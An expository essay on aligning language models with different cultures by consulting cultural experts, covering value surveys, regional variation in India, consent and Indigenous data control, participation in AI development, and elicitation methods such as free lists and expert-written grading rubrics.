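# Aligning language models with several cultures through the judgement of cultural experts

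## What cultural alignment is and why cultural experts are consulted

Cultural alignment is how closely a language model's answers fit the knowledge, norms and values of a stated group of people. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and people in every country now ask them everyday questions. Many of those questions have no single good answer. For example, when a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, in much of the English-speaking world the host can open it on the spot and thank the giver, but in Indonesia it is polite to set it aside and open it later.

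In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) included this question in a test of 9,261 situations from 75 countries. When the prompt named no country, the three models they tested defaulted to the norms of English-speaking countries. An Indonesian host who forgot to mention Indonesia would therefore probably get fluent, friendly advice that was wrong. People do forget such details, because they leave out what seems obvious to them. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models for facts such as the emergency number or the end of the tax year, in languages other than English and without naming a country. The United States answer appeared in 50 per cent of outputs, against an expected 26 per cent.

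One remedy is for developers to consult cultural experts, people who know a culture through study, practice or living in it. Developers can then incorporate the experts' judgements into the model or its tests.

### Knowledge, norms and values

Researchers in this field have not agreed on what "culture" means. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) criticize the field for relying on many different proxies for culture, and argue that culture is something people enact rather than a set of facts. In practice, the word covers three things, each of which requires different evidence.

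Cultural knowledge covers facts, such as what a festival involves, what goes into a dish, and which number to dial for an ambulance. A reference work or a few people with first-hand experience can usually settle whether a factual claim is right or wrong. Consulting people still takes care, because a custom may belong to only one region. In *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2025) showed doubtful items to three annotators from the country concerned and kept an item if at least one of them recognised it.

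Norms are rules about what is polite or proper, and they depend heavily on the situation. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time." The passenger should refuse and insist on paying, because the offer is part of *taarof*, the Persian system of ritual politeness. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) presents 450 role-play scenarios about taarof. In about 30 per cent of them, the ritual refusal would be a mistake. For example, a chief executive whose employee brings in a traditional tea for everyone should accept a cup. A list of polite phrases can't capture these differences, and neither can a general measure of politeness. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5 per cent of Llama 3's replies as polite, but only 41.7 per cent of its replies met Persian expectations where taarof was called for. Evidence about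 norms therefore has to come from someone who can judge a particular reply in a particular setting.

Values concern which of two good things, such as candour and harmony, matters more when they conflict. People in the same society have different priorities, and one informant can report only their own, so researchers normally study values by asking many people the same question.

Arif and colleagues showed experimentally that one kind of evidence is a poor substitute for another. In one of their situations, set in Thailand, a colleague has just presented a plan full of errors. They told the model the country, a relevant value (avoiding offence is important), the norm itself (people avoid direct criticism), or a combination of these, and checked whether its free-form advice fitted the documented custom. The norm implies that the errors should be raised indirectly, which the value alone does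 not specify. A value alone produced fitting advice in 61 to 75 per cent of cases, no better overall than naming the country. A norm alone reached 76 to 82 per cent, and a norm together with the country reached 93 to 96.

I would not rely on the exact percentages, because another model wrote the items from the country profiles of the Cultural Atlas, an Australian reference site, and two further models did most of the marking. Human annotators checked samples of the items and the marking and largely agreed with them. But "fitting" here means fitting a country profile, which is quite different from being judged fitting by, say, a Thai office worker.

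### How a model comes by its answers

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, a *token*, which may be a piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce the quantity

$$-\log p(\text{next word} \mid \text{text so far})$$

averaged over the whole body of text. A next word that the model rated at 50 per cent costs 0.69; one that it rated at 1 per cent costs 4.6. The cheapest strategy is to match whatever writers most often wrote. A custom that fills thousands of pages pulls hard on the weights, and one that appears on three pages hardly pulls at all.

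This stage produces a base model, which only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on a smaller set of questions with good answers. For the taxi ride, an example would pair the driver's offer with a reply like "No, I couldn't possibly." Training on preference comparisons usually follows. A person records which of two answers to the same question is better, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred one. Some developers train a second model to predict these judgements and use its scores as a reward, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Others train the model on the pairs directly. One way to do this is Direct Preference Optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Gohari Sadr and colleagues applied this method to taarof.

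A trained model can be adapted to a culture through its prompt, the text it receives when it is used. The prompt includes the user's question and often a system prompt, which is a standing instruction from the developer. Prompting is the easiest way to add a culture because it doesn't change the model's weights. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compares prompting with training a separate model for each culture and with asking in the local language. It argues that the first alternative requires many models and the second depends on the user.

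Experts can contribute at each of these points, by writing texts, model answers or instructions, or by choosing between answers. Their accuracy matters because an instruction that gets a custom wrong can be worse than no instruction. When Arif and colleagues gave models the country along with a false norm, the share of appropriate advice fell to between 16 and 43 per cent, lower in every model than with no cultural information. The models largely followed the stated norm whether or not it was true.

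### Surveys of values and country scores

Much of the research uses answers that social scientists have already collected instead of recruiting people. The answers usually come from the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of beliefs and values. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, by the Policy Institute at King's, reports that more than 450,000 people in 120 countries have answered the survey since 1981, on topics such as trust, national identity, immigration, gender equality and support for democracy. The seventh wave had 259 questions, which the organisers adapted to local languages and put to samples of the general population. An eighth wave began in January 2024.

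AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, show how such data become a yardstick. They took 30 of the questions and 303 matched pairs of respondents from Egypt and the United States, then instructed each model to answer as a person of the same region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. Such a description is a *persona*. One score counted exact matches with the real respondent. A softer one gave partial credit on questions with ordered options: if the model chose option $\hat{y}$, the person chose $y$ and the question had $n$ options, the score was

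$$1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{n - 1}$$

so that an answer one step away on a four-point scale earned two thirds of a point.

Country scores simplify culture further. The best known come from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who analysed surveys of IBM employees in dozens of countries around 1970. He scored each country on four dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism against collectivism, masculinity against femininity (roughly, competition against care and modesty), and uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with ambiguity). Later versions added long-term orientation and indulgence. The scores describe national averages and shouldn't be read as facts about any one person. They also don't specify how to act in a particular situation, such as what the Indonesian host should do with the present.

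Survey designers also decide in advance what to ask. In *Cultural Authenticity*, MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) instead asked residents of nine countries an open question about what they considered most important in their own culture, then used a model to sort the replies into eleven categories. Cuisine made up 14 per cent of the labels for France and about 1 per cent for India, a difference that a fixed questionnaire on moral attitudes would have missed. Architecture and physical spaces ranked first in every country, at 45 per cent on average, but some of the labelling is open to question. One Japanese reply listed shrines, temples, visits to graves and the festival of Obon, yet its labels included architecture and not religious ritual. Someone who visits those shrines might have labelled it differently. The team's own check found 97 per cent of labels accurate, but its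 members relied on machine translation for languages they did not speak well.

### Why ask people at all

The simplest reason to consult cultural experts is that much of this knowledge was never written down. *Through the Prism of Culture* (2025) concerns India's "little traditions", local practices of minority populations that pass from one generation to the next mainly through stories, folk songs and custom. Stepanyan and colleagues collected cultural items for 29 countries, first from Wikidata, a large public database, and then by asking a Google model for more in ten rounds, each time excluding what they already had. Landmarks and historical events made up about 90 per cent of the collection. They then asked community members in nine countries about food, clothing and festivals, and gained roughly 200 good items per topic that the earlier steps had missed. They chose these topics because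 they were thinly documented, so the yield for other topics could well be smaller.

Web text about a group of people often comes from outsiders. Writers seldom state their own identity, and a text that mentions "a blind person" was quite likely written by someone who can see. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, used 3,200 participants in the United States to compare models playing a member of a group with real members and with outsiders imitating members. On what life is like for a person with impaired vision, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 of 24 comparisons. When asked about immigration policy in that role, GPT-4 mentioned that it could not see images of the border. The effect varied by group, disappeared in simple labelling tasks, and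 was measured on models from 2023. However, it arises from who writes the training text, so a larger model trained on the same text would also show it.

In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) had five models write scripts in which a reporter interviews local people. The reporter sounded like an outsider in 6.5 per cent of GPT-4o's scripts set in the United States, but in 72.5 per cent of those set in Papua New Guinea.

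Translation alone does not make a model culturally aligned. French is an official language in 29 countries, as Mor-Lan and colleagues note, so a question in French does not reveal whether the asker lives under the laws of France, Haiti or Senegal. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) reviews evidence that test questions translated from English keep English speakers' assumptions about what everybody knows. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared two model families with World Values Survey data and found that better command of a language did not reliably bring better cultural alignment.

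Taarof complicates this argument. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues put their scenarios in Persian instead of English, DeepSeek V3's score on the cases that called for taarof rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. Evidently the models had already learned a good part of the norm but didn't apply it when prompted in English. Some cultural failures therefore need a better prompt rather than new knowledge. Persian speakers were still needed to establish which failures those were, and the native speakers in the study scored 81.8 per cent, well above any model.

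### Three meanings of "expert"

The literature uses "expert" for people in quite different positions, and sometimes for no person at all.

Specialists, such as the sociologists behind the cases in *Through the Prism of Culture*, have studied a culture or practise one of its crafts or professions. They can explain where a custom comes from and how it varies between regions, including regions where they have never lived.

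Ordinary members of a community know its culture from living in it. They are the authority on what they themselves would do or prefer, though they may never have needed to explain it. Many people are both members and experts. For example, the five reviewers of the taarof scenarios were native Persian speakers with backgrounds in linguistics, social science or language technology. Members can also disagree with expert sources. Gohari Sadr and colleagues drew their expected answers from academic and cultural references, and the eleven native speakers who took the test matched those answers 81.8 per cent of the time. The researchers treat this figure as the human ceiling, but the references may equally describe more formal manners than these eleven people practise.

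A simulated expert is a model, sometimes with special instructions or weights, that answers as a member of a culture would. Examples include the personas of AlKhamissi and colleagues and the "cultural experts" of *Whispers of Many Shores*, which are specially tuned configurations of a model. AlKhamissi and colleagues also simulated a specialist by prompting the model to reason like an anthropologist who had done long fieldwork. *CALM* (2026) instead uses "experts" to mean components inside a single model. Simulated experts are cheap and available at any time, but their knowledge comes from the training text or from people who supplied better material, so they cannot serve as independent evidence that a model represents a culture correctly.

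### How much of the research involves people

For *CULTUREMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) read and classified 378 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, published in the five years to the end of 2025. Thirteen of the papers, about 3 per cent, proposed a system with a human in the loop, while more than 70 proposed systems that rely on prompting. In those 13, people mostly supplied cultural expertise by correcting outputs, writing starting examples or writing questions meant to make the model fail.

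People are involved far more often at an earlier stage, when datasets are created. Of the 378 papers, 320 contributed datasets, and "cultural experts or native speakers" are among their most common sources, alongside web data, reference works and model-generated text. Because the reviewers counted experts and native speakers together, their count doesn't measure how often researchers consulted experts. Value surveys and social science theories appear much less often.

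The same papers define communities narrowly. Nearly 73 per cent use language as a proxy for culture and 22 per cent use a country or region. The remaining 5 per cent cover all other communities, including those based on faith, disability or profession. The research also focuses more on measurement than improvement. More than 100 papers contributed datasets on cultural knowledge, while fewer than 20 proposed a way to improve it.

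## Choosing the communities and experts and agreeing terms with them

Before recruiting anyone, a developer has to decide how to divide people into cultures. Most researchers use language or country, partly because both are easy to observe. A chatbot's developer knows what language a user writes in and can often work out roughly where the user is. Faith, caste and occupation are harder to observe, but on some questions they matter more than language or country.

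### Country, region, faith or occupation

Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, measured how well countries sort people by their values. They pooled 558 studies that had used Hofstede's four original dimensions, then split the variation in scores into differences between countries and differences inside them. The share that lies between countries is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

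where each $\sigma^2$ is a variance, the average squared distance from a mean. A share of 100 per cent would mean that compatriots never differed, and a share of zero that every country had the same average. The answer was 16 to 21 per cent, depending on the dimension, so 79 to 84 per cent of the variation lay within countries.

Occupation often explained more of the variation in work values than country did. Seven occupational groups, including workers, top managers and students, accounted for about half of the variation in power distance. Occupation also explained more of the variation in individualism than country did, but less of the variation in masculinity (12.8 against 18.5 per cent). In the researchers' example, a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away.

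The 80 per cent figure is easy to overinterpret. Suppose two equally large countries have bell-shaped distributions of some value, with the same spread. If 20 per cent of the variation lies between the countries, their averages are one standard deviation apart. The two distributions overlap by about 62 per cent, but a random person from the higher-scoring country would outscore a random person from the other about three times in four. Taras and colleagues also used the averages of whole samples rather than individual answers, so their within-country variation includes differences in whom each study happened to recruit.

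In *On "Nationology"*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) object to counting individual differences at all, because culture is by definition collective. They averaged World Values Survey answers within towns and regions, which cancels out much of the random variation between individuals, and found that nations captured most of the variation that remained. Ethnic, linguistic, religious and socio-demographic groups added a negligible amount.

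Part of this dispute is about purpose. A model needs the national average when asked what is typical in Indonesia, but that average leaves out variation that matters when the model advises one particular Indonesian. The two teams do disagree, however, about occupation and class. For the general public, I lean towards Akaliyski and colleagues, because the World Values Survey samples general populations, while respondents in the pooled studies averaged 29 years of age and 14 years of education.

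*Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries* (White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan, 2021) compared the survey answers of 243,118 people in 88 countries. People with the same religion and a similar level of commitment to it were more alike than others, both within and between countries, even when the comparison left out overtly religious values. Nationality was still the stronger predictor, which suggests choosing communities by faith as well as country. How much faith adds will vary by religion. According to LSE's *Religion binds people culturally across geographic borders* (2021), Christians, Jews and Buddhists resembled non-religious people on many dimensions, whereas Hindus and Druze differed greatly from them.

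Whichever unit a developer picks, most of its members will have a lot in common with outsiders. In *A New Way to Look at the Data*, Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018) compared groups defined by nation, faith, income, education, age and gender on 22 measures, and found that the responses of two groups overlapped by more than 90 per cent on average. Yemenis reported clearly more trust in science than Americans, yet 80 per cent of the responses still overlapped. An expert asked only how their community differs from others will probably leave out what it shares with them.

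All of these studies concern values and attitudes. Taras and colleagues accept that country may be the best unit for customs and language, but it isn't the best unit for customs in India. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, put 611 questions about everyday life to 25 people, five from each of five regions. They accepted an answer for a region if at least four of its five participants gave equivalent replies. Asked when shops usually offer discounts, participants from the north said Diwali, those from the east said Durga Puja, and those from the south said Diwali and Pongal.

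All five regions had an accepted answer to 132 of the questions, and they agreed on 52 of those, or 39.4 per cent. The marking was strict enough that "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers about festive clothes. Any two regions agreed on between 60 and 68 per cent of the questions for which both had an accepted answer, so the regions share a good deal. Answers also varied within regions. Participants from the east reached an accepted answer on only 276 of the 515 questions for which at least one region had one.

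Agreement was highest on traffic, where national rules apply, and lowest on festivals and rituals. A developer can therefore reasonably choose experts by country for questions about road rules, but needs regional experts, probably of several faiths, for questions about festivals. Recruiting "Indians" regardless of region could also reinforce an existing bias. When a question named no region, the eight models that Madhusudan and colleagues tested chose answers from central and northern India 30 to 40 per cent more often than expected.

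### What people want AI to handle with care

Developers can also ask the public which parts of a culture matter most. In *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026), van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues at Google surveyed 5,629 adults in 13 countries between September 2024 and January 2025. Respondents first said in their own words what culture means and what they consider most important in it. They then chose the three of 19 social identities that mattered most to their culture, and rated how sensitive each identity would be for AI to depict or describe. The researchers also asked whether any aspect of respondents' culture should *never* appear in generative AI tools. They call such limits "redlines".

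| Country | Identity chosen most often | Some aspects should never appear: yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Religion or tradition (53%) | 28% | 40% |
| Cameroon | Religion or tradition (71%) | 43% | 34% |
| France | Family (44%) | 29% | 37% |
| Germany | Religion or tradition (50%) | 33% | 37% |
| India | Religion or tradition (57%) | 39% | 39% |
| Indonesia | Ethnicity or tribe (74%) | 35% | 43% |
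| Italy | Education (60%) | 41% | 32% |
| Japan | Area where I live (53%) | 35% | 30% |
| Mexico | Religion or tradition (51%) | 23% | 41% |
| Nigeria | Ethnicity or tribe (70%) | 34% | 45% |
| South Korea | Family (40%) | 28% | 43% |
| United Arab Emirates | Religion or tradition (55%) | 42% | 33% |
| United States | Family (48%) | 32% | 35% |

The remaining respondents were not sure about redlines. Overall, 48 per cent chose "religion or tradition", more than any other identity, and about two thirds of those people also marked it as sensitive. The wording probably raised that figure, because "tradition" covers much of what people mean by culture and would have attracted people with no interest in religion. But respondents also mentioned religion unprompted when they described their redlines, naming prayers in Nigeria, ancestral libations in Cameroon and the church in France. Others named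 painful history, such as slavery in the United States. One German respondent wanted no people depicted at all, because of fake images.

van Liemt and colleagues see "a significant global consensus" that some cultural domains should be off limits. I think their own figures show something weaker. No country had a majority for redlines, and in eight of the 13 more people said no than yes. The samples also have gaps: Cameroon had 56 respondents, and everyone in the Nigerian sample was under 35.

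Respondents did broadly agree that an inaccurate result is worse than no result, so the researchers propose two tiers. A model would not generate material that people want kept out altogether, such as certain prayers and sacred rituals. It would generate other religious material only when it could do so accurately, perhaps with the help of authoritative sources. Someone would have to decide which prayers belong in which tier, and a minority of survey respondents can't decide that for everyone else. The survey is better used as a list of topics to consult people about before building anything.

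An identity's popularity among respondents is a poor guide to which communities to consult. Only 1 per cent of respondents chose disability as one of their three identities and 4 per cent chose caste, yet about 65 per cent of those who chose each one considered it sensitive (49 of 75 people for disability). A developer who consulted communities in order of popularity would never reach the ones that a majority is most likely to overlook.

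### Specialists, members and people who have moved away

Madhusudan and colleagues recorded regional customs including jallikattu, a bull-taming sport held at harvest time in southern India. A historian could explain where it came from and why people have fought over it in court. Someone who grew up in a village that holds it would know what visitors do on the day and which remarks would offend the hosts. Aligning a model requires both the historian's explanation and the villager's judgement of whether the model's advice to a visitor sounds right.

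Specialists and community members both have blind spots. Specialists may describe the formal version of a custom, as perhaps happened with taarof. Community members may assume that everyone does what their own family does. Requiring four out of five people to agree guards against this, but it also discards customs that really do vary. OpenAI recruited 261 specialists for IndQA, its test of Indian culture, whereas Madhusudan and colleagues wanted ordinary residents and found them through Prolific, a website for paid research studies.

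Rules about residence also affect who takes part. Madhusudan and colleagues required people to have spent most of their lives in their region, which excludes newcomers but could admit someone who had recently left. Van Liemt and colleagues required people to be living in the country, which admits newcomers and excludes emigrants. When asked what AI should never depict, one respondent in the United Arab Emirates answered "Pyramids and Egyptian monuments". That person may well have been an Egyptian living abroad, but the answer is counted as one from the Emirates.

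People in a diaspora, who live away from their community's place of origin, know things that residents don't. A Tamil family in Toronto can explain how to celebrate Pongal in January in Canada, and which customs their neighbours misunderstand. But they may remember their home town as it was when they left. A developer should therefore ask residents of Chennai about life there, and ask Tamil Canadians when the advice is for Tamil Canadians. If it put both groups under one label, it couldn't tell whether a custom was outdated or specific to emigrants.

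Developers often reach a community through one well-connected person or body, such as a temple committee, a language institute or a charity. These gatekeepers save time and can vouch for the project, but they also choose who gets heard. Van Liemt and colleagues suggest consulting the custodians of religious communities, such as local religious scholars in the Emirates, so that the definition of "sacred" comes from within the community. Scholars are the right people to ask whether a model has misread a sacred text, but they have no special authority on how young or less observant believers want a chatbot to talk about their faith, and they may have a stake in the answer. Developers can guard against this by recruiting some members through a route the gatekeeper doesn't control, such as Prolific, although it only reaches people who sign up for paid online studies.

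None of these people is a delegate, meaning someone whom a community has authorised to speak for it and can replace. The five participants from southern India had no such mandate, and nobody in the region could overrule them. Their own experience was enough to establish that bangles are a familiar gift for new parents there, but it did not entitle them to decide for the region what a model may do with its rituals.

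This should affect how developers phrase their questions. Participants can answer "What would you do?" from their own knowledge, but if asked "What do South Indians think?" they would be guessing about millions of strangers, and the guess may be a stereotype. The distinction also matters for consent, because people can agree to the use of their own answers but can't give away something that belongs to a whole community.

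### Consent, pay, credit and withdrawal

The terms for a survey are fairly standard. Van Liemt and colleagues obtained written consent, paid participants at locally relevant rates and let them withdraw at any time without penalty. Participants agreed that their anonymised answers could be published.

Withdrawal is harder once a model has been trained. A developer can delete a person's answers before training, but afterwards their influence is spread through weights that also reflect thousands of other examples, and there is no single place to remove them from. The developer can leave the answers out of the next version, but they will still affect the current one. An honest developer would therefore give a date in the consent form after which withdrawal applies only to future models.

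Publishing the data creates a similar problem. Madhusudan and colleagues put their complete dataset on two public websites, which lets other researchers check the work, but nobody can recall the copies people make. That would matter a great deal for a recording of a restricted ceremony, though it hardly matters for a question about shop discounts.

Projects usually pay participants a fee for their time. Microsoft researchers, for example, paid workshop participants £75 in Britain and 500 rupees in India. A fee suits someone who answers questions for an afternoon better than it suits an artist or storyteller, because a company may go on earning from their work for years. UbuntuAI, an exploratory project with African artists, proposes a dataset that companies would license, with a payout structure for the creators.

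Crediting participants can conflict with protecting their privacy. A specialist may want to be named, since this acknowledges their work and lets readers judge their standing, but someone describing caste discrimination in their own village may need anonymity. Developers can ask each participant before publication whether they want to be named.

### Who controls the data and the model

Indigenous peoples have been the most explicit about who should control cultural data, largely because outsiders have so often collected it without asking. Lydia Jennings, a citizen of the Pascua Yaqui Tribe and Huichol, is a professor of environmental studies at Dartmouth. As a doctoral student, she found culturally important information in public circulation without the full knowledge or consent of the communities it came from.

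The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) are a response to this problem. In a language model project, collective benefit would mean that the community gains something from the model, such as a tool it wants. Authority to control means that the community decides who may use its data and for what. Responsibility means that those who use the data must show the community how this benefits it, and ethics means putting the community's rights and wellbeing first at every stage, including after the project ends. Native News Online's *Indigenous Scholars Establish Guidelines for Governance of Indigenous Data in Scholarly Publishing* (2026) describes how a team led by Jennings applied the principles to academic publishing, which is relevant because most cultural datasets first appear alongside academic papers.

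Ordinary research consent covers little of this because it protects individuals, while authority to control belongs to a people. At a United Nations meeting, one speaker called for "free, prior, and informed consent" in AI, together with Indigenous control over cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. In practice, the community has to know what the developer intends to do and be able to refuse without pressure before the work begins.

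Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, went further and built its own technology. It combined archive recordings with new ones from fluent speakers, and in 2021 released a speech recognition model for te reo Māori, the Māori language. IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence* puts the model's accuracy at 92 per cent, higher than that of the large international technology companies' models. The magazine quotes Peter-Lucas Jones, a co-director: "In the digital world, data is like land." He believes that without control and guardianship of their data, indigenous people will be landless in the digital world too.

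Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga licence takes its name from the Māori word for guardianship. A guardian looks after something on behalf of others and isn't free to sell it to the highest bidder. Under an ordinary open licence, by contrast, anyone who follows the conditions may use the data, including a company that competes with the community's own tools.

Few communities have decades of recordings and their own engineers. One proposal for the rest is a *data commons*, a shared arrangement through which communities set the conditions for access to their linguistic and cultural data. UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre, discussed the idea with Indigenous leaders and others in New York in September 2026, and UNESCO published the conclusions on 21 October. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), the conclusions call for Indigenous peoples to have real decision-making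 power from the earliest stages of design, rather than just inclusion. A six-month training and mentoring programme will support five or six Indigenous-led projects.

AIthropology Lab points out that none of these commitments is binding, and that communities still have far less money, technical capacity and negotiating power than companies. It also notes that a technology company, Microsoft, helped to convene a discussion about the terms on which communities share their data. Microsoft's involvement could make the commitments more practical, but a community should probably take its own legal advice before signing anything.

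### Whether participation gives people real influence

A developer who consults people isn't obliged to act on what they say. Critics use the term "participation-washing" for projects that gain credibility from involving the public while the same people keep making all the decisions. Sloane and colleagues, who analysed the problem in machine learning, distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People whose data a company uses for training without consent or payment participate only as workers. A one-off focus group is consultation. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship that benefits both sides, in which the community helps to decide whether to build the system at all. Birhane and colleagues add further tests, including whether a project empowers the participants, whether they get something in return and how long it lasts.

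Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, applied a similar scale to the methods companies use on large general-purpose models. It runs from consultation through inclusion and collaboration to ownership. People who compare pairs of answers for reinforcement learning are only consulted, because the developer has already decided what counts as quality. Red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model fail, can reach inclusion if the participants discuss their findings with the developer, but the developer still decides what to fix.

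Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI was more ambitious. About 1,000 adults in the United States voted on principles for a model and proposed their own, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. However, the company kept the principles with high agreement and dropped controversial ones, such as those on whether to put individual or collective good first. This is a serious loss for cultural alignment, because one of the ways cultures are thought to differ is in how they balance the individual and the group.

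Suresh and colleagues argue that this kind of work runs into a "participatory ceiling", for two reasons. Companies have little incentive to share control, since they answer to shareholders and are seldom legally liable for what others do with their models. The models are also meant to work everywhere, while participants know most about particular places. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom, but much less about whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions" for a model that could be used for anything.

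Their remedy is to move most of the participation away from the central model. They propose a "subfloor" on top of this "foundation", which would hold shared data, specially trained models, audits and rules for one field, such as health care. Non-profits, unions, local governments or community groups would own it. The individual tools, called "surfaces", sit above it. In one of their examples, patient organisations pool recordings of different dialects and accents, train a shared transcription model and check it for known risks. Each clinic then decides with its patients whether to accept or refuse the tool. A clinic doesn't have to repeat the whole audit, and patients discuss a tool they might encounter.

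The same arrangement would suit cultural alignment well. For example, a federation of Tamil organisations could maintain a set of questions, approved answers and redlines for schools or hospitals to build on. The federation could correct many of the regional errors that Madhusudan and colleagues found without persuading an AI company to retrain its model.

There are limits to what the federation could correct. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that a specially trained model inherits the biases of the model it is built on. The company can also change or withdraw the central model, and most people will keep using the ordinary chatbot, which the federation hasn't changed. The paper's examples are hypothetical, though the researchers based them on real organisations and discussed them with people in each field. Te Hiku is better evidence that a community can gain real control, but it built a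 speech recogniser for one language, a much smaller task than building a general assistant.

A group that negotiates with a developer can at least find out in advance how much influence it will have. It can ask who decides when its experts and the company disagree about an answer, and whether it can stop a release. If the company decides both, the group's role is only advisory, and it can decide what to charge and what to share with that in mind.

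## Eliciting cultural knowledge through questions, rubrics and workshops

Once experts have agreed to take part, a developer has to record what they know in a form that other people can use, a step researchers call elicitation. The format matters because most people can easily list the foods of a festival but would struggle to write down how they recognise a tactless remark. Developers ask experts for lists, questions paired with good answers, marking criteria, reactions to examples, and questions that make a model fail. Most projects combine several of these.

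### Free lists

In a free list, a method from anthropology, the interviewer names a topic and the participant lists everything that comes to mind. *What interferes with conducting free lists?* gives the example "which medicinal plants do you know for treating wounds?" Items that many people mention early are probably the most important locally. Unusually long lists also help identify local specialists, whom a developer may want to interview further.

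Researchers often combine frequency and order into one score, called salience. In *The ethnoprimatology of the Maijuna of the Peruvian Amazon*, they did this with 50 people's lists of local primates. If a person lists $L$ items, the item in position $p$ scores

$$\frac{1 + L - p}{L}$$

and an item that the person leaves out scores zero. The salience of an item is its average score over all participants.

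Suppose three people list foods for the Tamil harvest festival of Pongal. The first person lists sweet rice first of four foods (a score of 1), the second lists it last of two (0.5) and the third last of three (0.33), so its salience, the average score, is 0.61. Sugarcane is second on the first list (0.75), first on the second (1) and missing from the third (0), so its salience is 0.58. The two foods almost tie, although all three people named sweet rice and only two named sugarcane, so a developer should also look at the plain counts.

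A free list has the advantage of letting participants decide what belongs to the topic. For *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati*, interviewers gave people in the Pacific island state one minute to name their traditional foods. The interviewers offered no examples and did not define "traditional" because they wanted to learn which foods the participants themselves considered traditional.

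A free list contains only words and short phrases. It may include "sugarcane" without showing what people do with it, so *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* recommends combining free lists with other methods, such as focus groups. It also warns that researchers can introduce bias when they group the answers into categories. A model probably introduced a similar bias when it labelled a Japanese reply about shrines and family graves as architecture.

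### Questions from personal experience

To choose test topics for their study of five Indian regions, Madhusudan and colleagues took eight areas of life from the Outline of Cultural Materials, an anthropological classification with more than 700 subcategories. GPT-4 then proposed eight to ten topics for each relevant subcategory. This approach covers subjects nobody would think to mention, such as how people behave in traffic, but gives residents no say in the topics.

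For *CulturALL*, Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked 15 volunteers to write questions from their own experience, in order to capture slang, unwritten social cues and local practices. The finished test has 2,610 questions in 14 languages about 51 countries and regions. Each question describes a situation, and the model must work out which cultural facts matter. In one example about flowers in China in late August, the model has to identify the festival held then and recall its customs and what different flowers symbolise.

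The fifteen volunteers can't have had first-hand experience of all 51 places. Those who wrote in Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese were Chinese nationals who had studied those languages for eight to twenty years. The team also searched Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, in Chinese for posts about every country, and had GPT-4o draft questions from them. A question about a Spanish-speaking country may therefore reflect what Chinese visitors notice there. The volunteers checked one another's questions and the model's drafts, and rejected 16.9 per cent of them.

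Lin and colleagues wanted a model to be able to mark the answers, so they kept questions with short, objective answers and turned the rest into multiple choice. This makes marking inexpensive and consistent, but it excludes most questions that ask for advice. For example, "How do I refuse a second helping without offending my aunt?" has several good answers and many bad ones, and no answer key could list them all.

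### Marking open answers with a rubric

Experts can make open-ended questions gradable by writing a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a test of this kind, released in November 2025, with 2,278 questions about India in 12 languages, counting Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English. The questions cover 10 domains, including food, law, religion and sport.

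The 261 experts who wrote and reviewed the questions included journalists, linguists, a chess grandmaster, a professor who studies the temples of Odisha and a Telugu actor with more than 750 films. For each question, experts supplied an English translation, an ideal answer and a rubric that gives more points to more important criteria. Their peers reviewed the material, and the experts revised it until it was approved. A model judge, which is a model that grades other models' output, then checks whether an answer meets each criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the points available. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology has since used rubrics and a model judge for the cultural knowledge test in *Inspect India Evals* (2026).

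Suppose a question asks why families let the pot boil over at Pongal. The criteria and points here are invented:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the overflow stands for plenty | 10 | Met | Missed |
| Connects the festival with the harvest | 7 | Met | Met |
| Mentions that people shout "Pongalo Pongal" | 4 | Missed | Met |
| Does not treat the overflow as a cooking mistake | 4 | Met | Met |

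Answer A earns 21 of 25 points (84 per cent) and answer B earns 15 (60 per cent). Both meet three of the four criteria, so they would tie at 75 per cent if every criterion were worth the same. The gap comes entirely from the expert's opinion that the meaning of the custom matters more than the shout.

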